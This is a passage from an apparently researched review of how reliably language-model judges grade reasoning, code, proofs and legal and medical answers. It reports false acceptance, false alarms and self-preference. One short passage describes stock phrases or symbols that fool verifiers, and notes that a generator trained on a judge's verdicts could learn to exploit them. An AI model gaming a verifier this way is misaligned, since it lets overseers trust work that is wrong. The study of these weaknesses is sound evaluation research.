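Judges also defer to references when they award marks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on marking 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Their averaged marks were off by 13% of the available marks with no reference, 8% with the official solution and 32% with a false solution. Individual human markers differed from the agreed human mark by 5% on average. The prompt told the models to mark strictly by comparison with the solution, so they were partly following instructions.

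But judges don't always accept the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct reference answers to short factual questions with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by the reference anyway. On one set of science questions, the swap reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at grading by the reference from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the false reference, apparently because it contradicted what they had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any set. A wrong reference may mislead a judge more easily about frontier physics than about simple facts, because the judge has no firm answer of its own to compare with it.

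A full reference solution can help a judge more than a bare answer, because it contains steps to compare. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had six models score 435 proofs out of 7 points each. Many of the proofs were for problems with no final answer to match. With no reference, GPT-5's grades were off by 1.7 points on average. A reference solution reduced this error to 1.4 points, and adding a marking scheme reduced it to 1.1. All six models graded too generously when they had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme.

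References can even make judges worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer. But when judges of news summaries already had the original article, adding a correct reference summary removed most of the article's benefit.

### When long reasoning makes an answer look right

The reasoning also influences how judges assess the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judges only whether an answer was correct, and tested whether seeing the reasoning behind it changed their verdict. Models answered 500 questions from each of several datasets, including the factual questions in Natural Questions. The judge saw either the answer alone or the answer with the generator's reasoning. Without reasoning first, it had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was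 correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were right 23% of the time. When the model judged these answers, it accepted 58% of them without seeing the reasoning and 88% when it saw the reasoning. The table shows false acceptance rates on Natural Questions for answers from two generators, calculated from the published shares.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: answer only | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: answer only | With reasoning |
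|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 92% | 34% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning fooled only the weaker judges, while DeepSeek-V3.1's fooled all of them. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when the answer is wrong.

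They also conclude that strong judges can use reasoning to judge better, but the evidence is thin. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw Qwen3-8B's reasoning, it agreed with the answer key more often (84% of the time, up from 76%), but its false alarm rate rose from 9% to 44%. It had mostly become stricter, which raises agreement when three-quarters of the answers are wrong. Its net discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.48. GPT-4o's also fell slightly, and only DeepSeek-V3.1's rose, from 0.46 to 0.52.

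To see what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. In another version, they made that sentence false by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of all answers that each judge accepted. About 45% of these answers were right.

| Judge | Original reasoning | Four true sentences added | One of the four made false |
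|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 61% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 18% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24% | 1% | 1% |

For three of the four judges, most of the drop came from the true sentences. Making more of the sentences false had no consistent further effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted so few answers that it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones. The odd sentences have no bearing on whether the answer is right, so these judges seem to have responded to how coherent the reasoning looked. Judges that could think before replying might do better. Also, "uncertain" is a milder verdict than "wrong".

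### How to test for checking

A test of whether a judge can check reasoning should include a condition in which the judge doesn't see the correct answer. Some researchers also hide the answer the reasoning reaches. *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (2026), which tests reasoning about images that contain text, deletes the final-answer line before the judge reads the reasoning. Deleting the line helps less if an earlier step already gives the result or if the judge can easily solve the problem.

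Researchers should also report results separately for chains with right and wrong answers. An overall detection rate depends heavily on the share of flawed chains that end in a wrong answer. In the physics study, that share was 78%, high enough that a rule that didn't use the reasoning at all looked better than any judge that wasn't given the answer. The set also needs valid chains with right answers to measure false alarms.

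Swapping the answer supplied to the judge takes little extra work, because the test needs no new solutions or labels for the reasoning. If the verdicts change a lot, the judge's score with the true answer partly measures how much it relies on that answer.

Solutions that reach the right answer despite an error in the reasoning are hard to find in sufficient numbers. Researchers need roughly 100 of them to measure a detection rate of about 50% to within 10 percentage points. About one in ten of the physics solutions were of this kind, so collecting 100 would mean labelling about 950. Planting errors that leave the answer unchanged takes much less work, but judges may find those errors easier or harder to catch than natural ones.

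## What makes a wrong verdict more likely?

Sun and colleagues classified what judges wrote before their verdicts and found that many judges solved the problem first and then confirmed the answer, instead of tracing each step. Such a judge depends on its own solution, so its verdicts should vary with the difficulty of the problem, how visible the generator's mistakes are, and the judge's own ability to solve such problems.

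Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured all three effects by having 15 models judge each other's solutions and their own. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 solutions to each of 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks. About half the problems were mathematics, and the rest were mostly multiple-choice questions that test academic knowledge or logical reasoning. For each model and problem, the researchers picked eight solutions, four right and four wrong where possible, and all 15 models judged them without the answer key.

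Like Lu and colleagues, they counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the answer key. In both studies, a false alarm means rejecting a solution with the right final answer, and a false acceptance means accepting one with a wrong final answer.

### Harder problems bring more false alarms

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that solved it, averaged over all 15 models. They split the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. As problems got easier, judges accepted more of the correct solutions, in every subject and every model family. The share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend.

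One of their examples suggests why. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and moving either of those two makes the contents match, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Only 7.5% of attempts got this right, including one by the small model Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4o, as judge, correctly stated that either of two balls out of the six would work, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected Qwen2.5-3B's solution.

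Another model checked GPT-4o's explanations and found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems.

Some of the remaining 60% or so of false alarms may not be mistakes. The prompt told judges to identify any mistakes in the solution, but the labels depended only on the final answer. A judge that correctly objected to an invalid step in a solution with the right answer would therefore be counted as raising a false alarm. The experts who labelled ProcessBench found that such solutions are more common on hard problems. Multiple-choice questions also let a solution reach the right answer by a lucky guess. The study is therefore good evidence that judges recognise right answers less reliably on hard problems, but weaker evidence that they reject valid reasoning more often on those problems.

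The researchers repeated the analysis with two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These judges also accepted more correct solutions as problems got easier. Unlike the other judges, they caught more wrong solutions on easier problems too.

### Stronger generators make less visible errors

The false acceptance rate depended heavily on which model wrote the solution. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly every judge showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. Judges' acceptance of correct solutions varied much less and was mostly above 70%, whichever model wrote them.

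Strong generators may fail only on the hardest problems, which would make their errors harder to catch. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once.

They attribute the pattern to the kind of error. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the solver must find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly listed two cases that give an even sum and one that gives an odd sum, but then added all three probabilities and got 1. A reader can see that something is wrong without solving the problem, because the solution contradicts itself. Across the 15 generators, self-contradictions, basic slips and missing final answers became less frequent as the models got stronger. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there.

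Wrong answer keys could add to the effect. If the key is wrong, every generator appears to fail, so the problem stays in the comparison. A strong generator's answer, though marked wrong, is then more likely than a weak one's to be correct, and a judge is right to accept it if so. The researchers rechecked the marking with several programs and two models, but this would catch mismatched formats, not a faulty key. Still, bad keys seem unlikely to explain most of a 51-point rise.

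Pandit and colleagues found something similar using experts' labels for each step, which don't depend on an answer key. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged one another's olympiad solutions, and all three caught errors most easily in those by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator. But the generator's strength was not the only factor, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were the hardest to catch even though GPT-5 wrote more error-free solutions.

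The effect makes filtering most useful for fairly weak generators. On 181 mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower than that of the larger Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap among accepted solutions was 2.5 points.

Judges accept some text for reasons unrelated to the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers used in training, reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average false acceptance rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A generator trained on a judge's verdicts could learn to produce such text, and a test with ordinary solutions would not reveal the weakness.

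### A better solver is not always a better judge

Across all problems, models that solved more were also better judges, and the relationship was nearly linear. Zhou and colleagues found different patterns when they separated the problems by difficulty. The examples in the table come from mathematics, and the values are approximate.

| Share of attempts that solve the problem | Balanced accuracy as the judge's solving ability rises | Example |
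|---|---|---|
| 10–30% (hard) | levels off at 0.65 in mathematics, flat in other subjects | Qwen3-32B solves 60% of the problems in the upper half of this range and Qwen2.5-72B solves 40%, but both score 0.7 |
| 40–50% (medium) | rises steadily | a model that solves half scores 0.70, and Qwen3-32B, which solves 80%, scores 0.75 |
| 80–90% (easy) | rises steadily, then steeply once the judge solves about 90% | |
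| 90–100% (easiest) | varies between judges that solve nearly everything | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve almost all, but their scores differ by 0.1 |

On medium problems, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9, so the data lie close to a line, but the line is not steep. In the example, a solve rate 30 points higher went with balanced accuracy only 5 points higher.

Almost any judge can solve the easiest problems, so differences between judges on these problems must come from something other than solving ability. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one factor is the ability to notice subtle errors in another model's work. A judge's scores as a solver are therefore little help in choosing a judge for easy problems.

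Judges did worse than chance on hard logic questions, and solving the problem first can explain this too. Suppose a question has three options, and a judge always chooses a wrong one and accepts only solutions that agree with it. The judge rejects every correct solution. When the generator is also wrong, it could have picked either of two wrong options, so the judge accepts about half of the wrong solutions and rejects the other half. Balanced accuracy is then (0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.25. With ten options, the same judge would reject eight in nine wrong solutions and score 0.44. With open-ended answers, two models rarely make the same mistake by chance, so the score would be close to 0.5. This fits the results, since only the logic and reading set, which included questions with three or four options, had scores below chance.

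A stronger judge also has little advantage over a weaker one where no judge helps much. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very hard problems, on very easy ones and with strong generators. In those conditions, neither judge raised the generator's accuracy by much more than 10 points.

The main patterns for problem difficulty and generator strength held when the researchers used a larger judge, Qwen3-235B, and when they changed the prompt to tell the judge to solve the problem first or to check step by step. However, the difficulty bands depend on the 15 models, so a problem that is hard for these models may be easy for a stronger one.

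### Judges and their own families

Zhou and colleagues treated a judge's ability as a single quantity. Lu and colleagues asked whether it also depends on which model wrote the solution. They tested 37 models from seven families on nine datasets, and their main comparison of judges used 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models in other families.

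Their main measure was verifier gain, the increase in the share of correct answers after filtering. An invented example shows why accuracy can mislead. Suppose a generator gets 60% of its answers right, and three judges filter them:

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, same family | 70% | 30% | 70% | 78% | 18 points |
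| Large, same family | 95% | 40% | 81% | 78% | 18 points |
| Large, another family | 95% | 20% | 89% | 88% | 28 points |

Of every 100 answers, the large judge from the same family accepts 57 correct ones (95% of the correct answers) and 16 wrong ones (40% of the wrong answers), so 78% of the answers it accepts are correct (57 ÷ 73). The small judge is 11 points less accurate but just as useful as a filter, because it accepts fewer wrong answers.

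Larger judges were generally more accurate and raised fewer false alarms, but their false acceptance rate often rose when they judged models in their own family. Better solvers tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves or models in their own family, and slightly fewer from other families. Gains were generally largest when the judge came from another family and smallest when a model judged its own solutions. For the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-judging was minimal.

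Lu and colleagues offer two explanations, the first of which is similarity between models' solutions. They converted solutions into numerical vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar the vectors were for each pair of models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. For pairs from different model families, greater similarity was also associated with lower gains, but for pairs from the same family the gains were too small to show a clear relationship.

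The second explanation is that some models already check their work while solving a problem. If a model has already corrected the errors it can detect, a second check by the same model will find few more. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This is a crude measure, since a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

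Neither explanation requires favouritism. A third possibility is that a strong model judging itself is also judging a strong generator, whose errors are hard for any judge to see. In the comparison within families, the largest model judges only its smaller relatives. Their errors should be easier to catch, yet false acceptance often rose with the judge's size. This is stronger evidence and points to a real family effect, though each family had only four to seven models.

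The family labels are also imperfect, because the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on its own model's output. Some pairs labelled as different families are therefore closely related, so the study may understate the benefit of using an unrelated judge.

#### Separating favouritism from hard-to-see errors

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' false acceptance rates on their own work and on the work of unrelated models. Judges had to say whether a program would pass a given test, and their verdicts were checked by running the program. The rate on the judge's own work was 20 times as high for GPT-5, 6 times for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Qwen3-235B the ratio was 0.8, with an interval that included 1, which means no difference. Most ratios were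 close to 1 on a second benchmark, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as "no commas".

GPT-5's ratio may overstate its bias, because GPT-5 is a strong programmer and its few failures may be unusually hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias persists when they control for task difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues' results show that task difficulty is not the same as the visibility of the error. Simple comparisons can also mix bias with real differences in quality, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of family preference.

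Giving the same errors to an outside judge is a better test of whether a model is lenient toward its own work. In Pandit and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so the likely reason is that those errors were hard to spot. Gemini's verdicts on correct steps are better evidence that it favors its own work. It accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, though unfamiliar methods or a different style of proof could also explain that gap.

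Overall, the evidence supports using a judge from another model family, whatever the cause of self-preference. A panel of judges from different families also helps, but less than its size suggests. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among judges from five families, self-preference fell but did not disappear. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine frontier judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

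### Is checking easier than solving?

In Lu and colleagues' study, judges helped most with competition mathematics from AIME, grade-school word problems, Sudoku, and 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle. 3SAT shows why, since finding a solution to a large puzzle can take far longer than checking one. In the study's example, the solver has to choose true or false for the letters a to d so that six conditions all hold, including "d or a or c" and "b or not a or d". All six conditions include d, so anyone can confirm that setting d to true works by reading down the list.

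Judges helped less with questions about science, social science and everyday facts, and with matrix multiplication. A judge needs the same knowledge as the solver to check whether a chemical has a certain property, and it more or less has to redo the multiplication to check a matrix product.

Recent studies disagree on whether language models are better at checking answers than at solving problems. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that models are often less accurate at checking than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. Pandit and colleagues found the reverse for olympiad solutions. People often assume that checking is easier in general. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces this idea to research on memory, where recognising something differs from recalling it, and to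 computer science, where finding a solution and checking one are separate problems.

The studies do not count the same things:

| Study | Solving score | Checking score | Which was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* | accuracy at solving the tasks | accuracy at judging proposed solutions | often solving |
| Sun and colleagues | share of problems with the right final answer | share of flawed solutions with right answers that the judge rejected | solving |
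| Pandit and colleagues | share of the model's own steps that experts marked correct | share of those steps on which the model's verdict matched the experts' | checking |

A judge's accuracy can depend on the share of correct solutions in the set it checks. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems and, as a judge, accepts 95% of correct solutions and rejects half of the wrong ones. On its own solutions, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 90.5% of its verdicts are right, slightly above its solving score, so checking looks easier than solving. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the same model, with the same error rates, gives the right verdict only 72.5% of the time, and checking looks much harder.

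Pandit and colleagues' comparison also sets a low standard. A model that calls all its own steps correct gets a checking score equal to its solving score. It scores higher if the wrong steps it catches outnumber the right steps it rejects. Across their whole dataset, experts marked 58% of steps correct. With that mix, a judge that caught only 30% of the wrong steps and rejected 5% of the right ones would score 68%. Their result shows that the models could find some of their own errors, but a model could get the same result while missing most of them.

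The kind of error also affects how likely a wrong verdict is. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models miss small, local errors in nearly correct solutions. Hard2Verify also counts errors inherited from earlier steps, so a judge that notices one mistake can earn credit for several steps.

These differences could explain much of the disagreement. Both studies describe judges that are better at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work, so the judges look less accurate when more of the work is wrong. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* also found that explicit marking criteria improved checking, so part of the difficulty may come from an unstated standard.

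Sun and colleagues scored each kind of solution separately, so the mix of solutions can't explain their result. But they held the models to a stricter standard as judges than as solvers. A model got credit for solving a problem if its final answer was right, and nobody checked whether its solution skipped steps. As judges, the models had to reject solutions that skipped steps.

The comparison with people is still informative, because Sun and colleagues gave people and models the same two tasks. People were only 6 points worse at grading the flawed solutions than at solving problems, and they spent less time grading than solving. The models wrote more when grading the flawed solutions than when solving problems, which suggests that grading was not the easier task for them.

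Checking is therefore easier than solving when the answer can be tested quickly, as in Sudoku. But when a judge has to decide whether each step is valid, a high score at solving similar problems is a poor predictor of how many bad steps it will accept.

### A false acceptance rate belongs to more than the judge

Published error rates for model-based verifiers vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* cites one verifier with a false acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false alarm rate of 16.2% on MATH-500. For another, AceMath-7B-RM, it cites a false acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false alarm rate of 39.2%. The wrong solutions used to test AceMath-7B-RM were artificially corrupted, so although it seems far stricter, these figures don't establish how much of the difference comes from the verifiers rather than the solutions.

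The second part can be large. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-72B had a false acceptance rate of 32% with one generator and 83% with another. A false acceptance rate describes a judge, a generator and a set of problems together, not the judge alone. The same is true of the false alarm rate, although it depends more on the problems than on the generator.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical analysis of systems that check each output several times, assigns each wrong output its own probability of acceptance. A judge's overall rate of accepting wrong outputs is then an average over the errors a particular generator makes, and two judges with the same average can behave very differently over repeated checks.

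Suppose a judge has a false acceptance rate of 30%, and a solution has to pass three checks by that judge. If every flawed solution has an independent 30% chance of passing each check, only 2.7% will pass all three (0.3³). If instead 30% of flawed solutions always pass and the rest never do, 30% will pass all three, and the repeated checks add nothing. Using three different judges has the same problem if they tend to accept the same flawed solutions.

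According to the analysis, researchers should measure false acceptance on the generator's own errors, not on synthetic errors or another model's. For example, to estimate how often a judge will accept Qwen3-32B's mistakes, they need a sample of mistakes that Qwen3-32B made on the kind of problem where they plan to use it.

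## Do results from mathematics hold for other kinds of reasoning?

In mathematics, a step usually follows from earlier ones by rules that every competent reader accepts, but in other fields it may depend on facts or conventions that are not stated in the chain of reasoning.

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja et al., 2025) gives an example from US civil procedure. Marla leaves Montana for a two-year course in Denver and has no firm plans for afterwards. Her legal home, or domicile, is the place where she lives and intends to stay indefinitely. In law, someone with no definite plan to leave intends to stay indefinitely, so her domicile is Colorado. Many models answer Montana because the course lasts only two years. A judge that takes "indefinitely" in its everyday sense will accept this faulty step.

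Even with the definition, the verdict can be debatable. As the judge, GPT-4o rejected a step that called Marla's intent "somewhat ambiguous", but Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous.

Experts also disagree more in some fields than in others. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), pairs of experts marked several kinds of material. Programmers agreed 97% of the time on whether a program was correct, but two clinicians chose the same answer to a hard exam question only 61% of the time. Some of the clinicians' disagreement with the answer key may come from differences between British and American practice. In Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar, one expert objected to 18 of 48 questions because speakers disagree about whether breaking a certain rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

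Errors in legal reasoning also differ in kind from errors in mathematics. Mishra and colleagues' annotators applied 131 error labels to the steps of legal arguments, and 115 of them were for misinterpretations, such as misreading a rule, applying only part of it or ignoring a relevant fact. Eight were for invented facts and eight for irrelevant premises. An irrelevant premise can be true and logically sound, so most graders of mathematics would accept it.

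The reasons judges wrongly reject correct answers can differ between mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. In *SLMJury*, small judges sometimes rejected correct competition mathematics because of unusual notation or an unfamiliar derivation. On general questions, they rejected correct answers when they misread the context.

### The same judges on different material

FindTheFlaws has five datasets. Two contain solutions to university-level mathematics and science questions (TheoremQA and GPQA), with planted errors that people reviewed or rewrote. The third contains short Python programs, half of them with planted bugs. The fourth contains GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions (MedQA), with errors that GPT-4 made itself. The fifth contains arguments by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for both the right and the wrong answer to questions about law, surgery and Lojban, and experts marked every sentence.

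The table gives net discrimination, calculated from the published rates. The judges are models from 2024 and early 2025 that stronger ones have since replaced, so their scores are outdated and the differences between rows are more useful.

| Material | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA solutions | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.51 | not measured |
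| GPQA solutions | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.22 | not measured |
| Python programs | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Medical exam answers | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Law, by sentence | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Lojban, by sentence | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The judge with the highest score on TheoremQA, o3-mini, also came first on science, programs and both medical sets, but it came last on law. There it accepted 52% of the flawed sentences (95% interval 32% to 71%), compared with 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (9% to 20%). The law set covers only ten questions, but the two intervals do not overlap.

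The human scores vary even more. Experts scored well above every model on Lojban, but three of these four models beat a clinician at judging medical exam answers. That result doesn't mean the models had better medical judgment, because Recchia and colleagues had mostly picked questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and the labels seem to follow the exam's answer key, so a model that had seen the exam in training would have an advantage. Humans scored 0.81 on surgery, where their score is a majority vote of three clinicians on sentences whose labels two experts had already agreed on. The gap between the human scores on these two medical sets is wider than the gap between surgery and any other subject in the table.

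GPT-4o also made different kinds of mistakes on different material. It accepted 52% of the flawed medical answers and rejected only 2% of the sound ones. On GPQA, it accepted 25% of the flawed solutions and rejected 34% of the sound ones.

A poorly chosen score can exaggerate the difference in a judge's performance between subjects. Recchia and colleagues' charts use F1 with "correct" as the positive verdict. This score falls as the share of flawed sentences rises, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Llama-3.3-70B scores 0.87 on surgery, where 31% of sentences are flawed, 0.79 on law, where 47% are, and 0.66 on Lojban, where 62% are. If half the sentences in each set were flawed, the same error rates would give 0.77, 0.77 and 0.74, and Llama's net discrimination is almost identical on all three subjects.

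### Code reviewers that reject working code

Code is useful for testing judges because running a program can show whether it works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, judges received a description of what a Python function should do and decided whether a program met it. They could not run the program. The test set contains a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks.

Judges were asked for only a verdict in one prompt, and for a verdict and an explanation in another. In the fullest prompt, judges that answered "no" were asked to explain the fault and fix it. The table shows results on HumanEval, a collection of 164 short programming tasks. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false alarm rate.

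| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2%, 26% | 0%, 59% | 0%, 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2%, 26% | 1%, 34% | 1%, 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9%, 26% | 7%, 23% | 5%, 34% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7%, 36% | 15%, 31% | 5%, 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17%, 57% | 7%, 87% | 6%, 84% |

With the fullest prompt, all five judges rejected more correct programs than when they gave only a verdict. GPT-4o changed the most, and its net discrimination fell from 0.71 to 0.27. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects, and it made Gemini slightly better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

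This is probably because a request to explain and repair faults implies that there are faults to find. It is not evidence that reasoning makes judges worse. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so a judge could not use its written explanation to reach the verdict.

Across all the judges and tasks, the explanations for 4,190 false alarms mostly fell into four groups. In 48%, the judge claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error. In 14%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the description. In 13%, it alleged mistakes at boundary values, and in 12%, it misread the description. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

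The choice of bugs and the prompt can change whether a judge is too strict or too lenient with code. GPT-4.1 was too lenient in mathematics, where it passed 80% of flawed olympiad solutions, but judges can be too lenient with code as well. On the Python programs in FindTheFlaws, GPT-4o accepted 42% of the buggy ones and rejected 18% of the correct ones. Like the study that found judges too strict with code, FindTheFlaws uses short Python programs with mostly planted bugs. But it includes only bugs that an earlier GPT-4 had missed, and a related model will probably miss many of them too.

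When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, software can run both versions, a remedy that most other subjects lack. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* overturned the rejection if the original passed its tests and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. This cut GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval from 71% to 23% and raised its false acceptance rate only from 0% to 2%. However, the procedure used the benchmark's own tests, and a judge is less necessary when good tests already exist. On QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms whose tests are often shallow, false acceptance rose by 2.5 percentage points for most judges.

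### Right verdict, wrong defect

Judges of code, like judges of proofs, can reject faulty work without correctly identifying the fault. When the judges in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* correctly rejected buggy HumanEval programs, their explanations nearly always gave the right symptom, such as incorrect output, but named the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time.

In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested two language-model judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on programs that simulate heat, waves and fluids. They took 32 working simulations and damaged a copy of each, for example by flipping a sign, so that it still ran but got the physics wrong. The judges read each program and could then run it and test its output.

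With extended thinking, the older model rejected 120 of the 128 damaged programs (four versions of each, with different comments and variable names) and the newer one rejected 124, so their detection rates were similar. But the older model identified none of the real defects in 31% of the programs it correctly rejected, while the newer one always identified at least one. If a rejection counts only when it identifies a real defect, their detection rates are about 65% and 97%.

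In one case, an earlier configuration of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended thinking, attributed a simulation's blow-up to the calculation of a shock wave's speed. That calculation was identical in the working version, and the cause was a reversed subtraction elsewhere. Someone who followed the judge's advice would have changed correct code and left the fault in place.

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded these explanations, with the working version for comparison. In a sample of 20, a human expert agreed with Gemini 19 times about whether the judge had named a real defect.

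It can also be unclear how serious a flaw must be to make a simulation invalid. The programs were textbook examples that used simple methods, so a judge could correctly criticise one that the researchers had labelled valid. Berman and colleagues therefore asked for a score from 0 to 10 as well as a verdict, and checked whether each damaged program scored lower than the working version. This comparison doesn't depend on where the judge draws the line between valid and invalid. With extended thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the order wrong in 15% of pairs before it ran the code and 6% afterwards.

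In a separate test, eight open models judged whether a program, its equations, a description and its numerical output all matched. They reported a mismatch in 63% of cases where the code was damaged, but also in 47% of cases where everything matched. The difference between these rates, or net discrimination, was 0.16, so the models barely distinguished damaged code from sound code.

#### Checking a structured record

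Security reviewers need the right defect identified because they have to fix it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses memory after releasing it. A model correctly reported this kind of bug but put it in the wrong place because it relied on an outdated comment about what another function did. A plain judge relied on the same comment and accepted the explanation.

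Their alternative, VERA, has the model fill in a record instead of writing prose. The record lists each variable, the operations on it, the order of events and the conclusion. Ordinary software does most of the checking, for instance by looking for a claimed release of memory in the code. A language model checks the parts that need interpretation.

To compare VERA with a plain judge, Hu and colleagues planted errors in records in 13 ways, such as deleting a step or flipping the verdict. The plain judge read the same records with the same list of things to check. These are the shares of planted errors found for bugs that use memory after its release:

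| Planted error | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the wrong order | 100% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Gap in the sequence of steps | 59% | 16% | 73% | 100% |
| Verdict contradicts the record | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Unsupported assumption | 33–97%, depending on the model used | 34% | 32% | 96% |

Software was very good at checks with an exact answer, such as the order of events. It had no clear advantage in checking for unsupported assumptions, which VERA leaves to a language model.

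Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats a plain judge on every check that software performs. Their published results don't support this for Mistral Large, which found more of the missing steps than VERA did and never reported a missing step in records damaged in other ways. It did report some other faults too often. In 19% of records with a sound verdict, it claimed that the verdict contradicted the rest of the record.

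These over-reporting rates come from records with a different planted error, so they aren't false alarm rates on clean records. The study's headline claim that VERA exposes 87% of the errors a plain judge misses needs even more caution, because it comes from cases where VERA reported an error and a judge reading ordinary prose did not, and nobody independently checked which was right.

### Law and medicine

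Mishra and colleagues tested a judge built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 537 steps of legal reasoning by four older models. Four students had marked the steps with the help of expert answers. Adding up the published counts gives a false acceptance rate of 13% and a false alarm rate of 11% for individual steps. For whole arguments, the false alarm rate was 22% (8 of 36).

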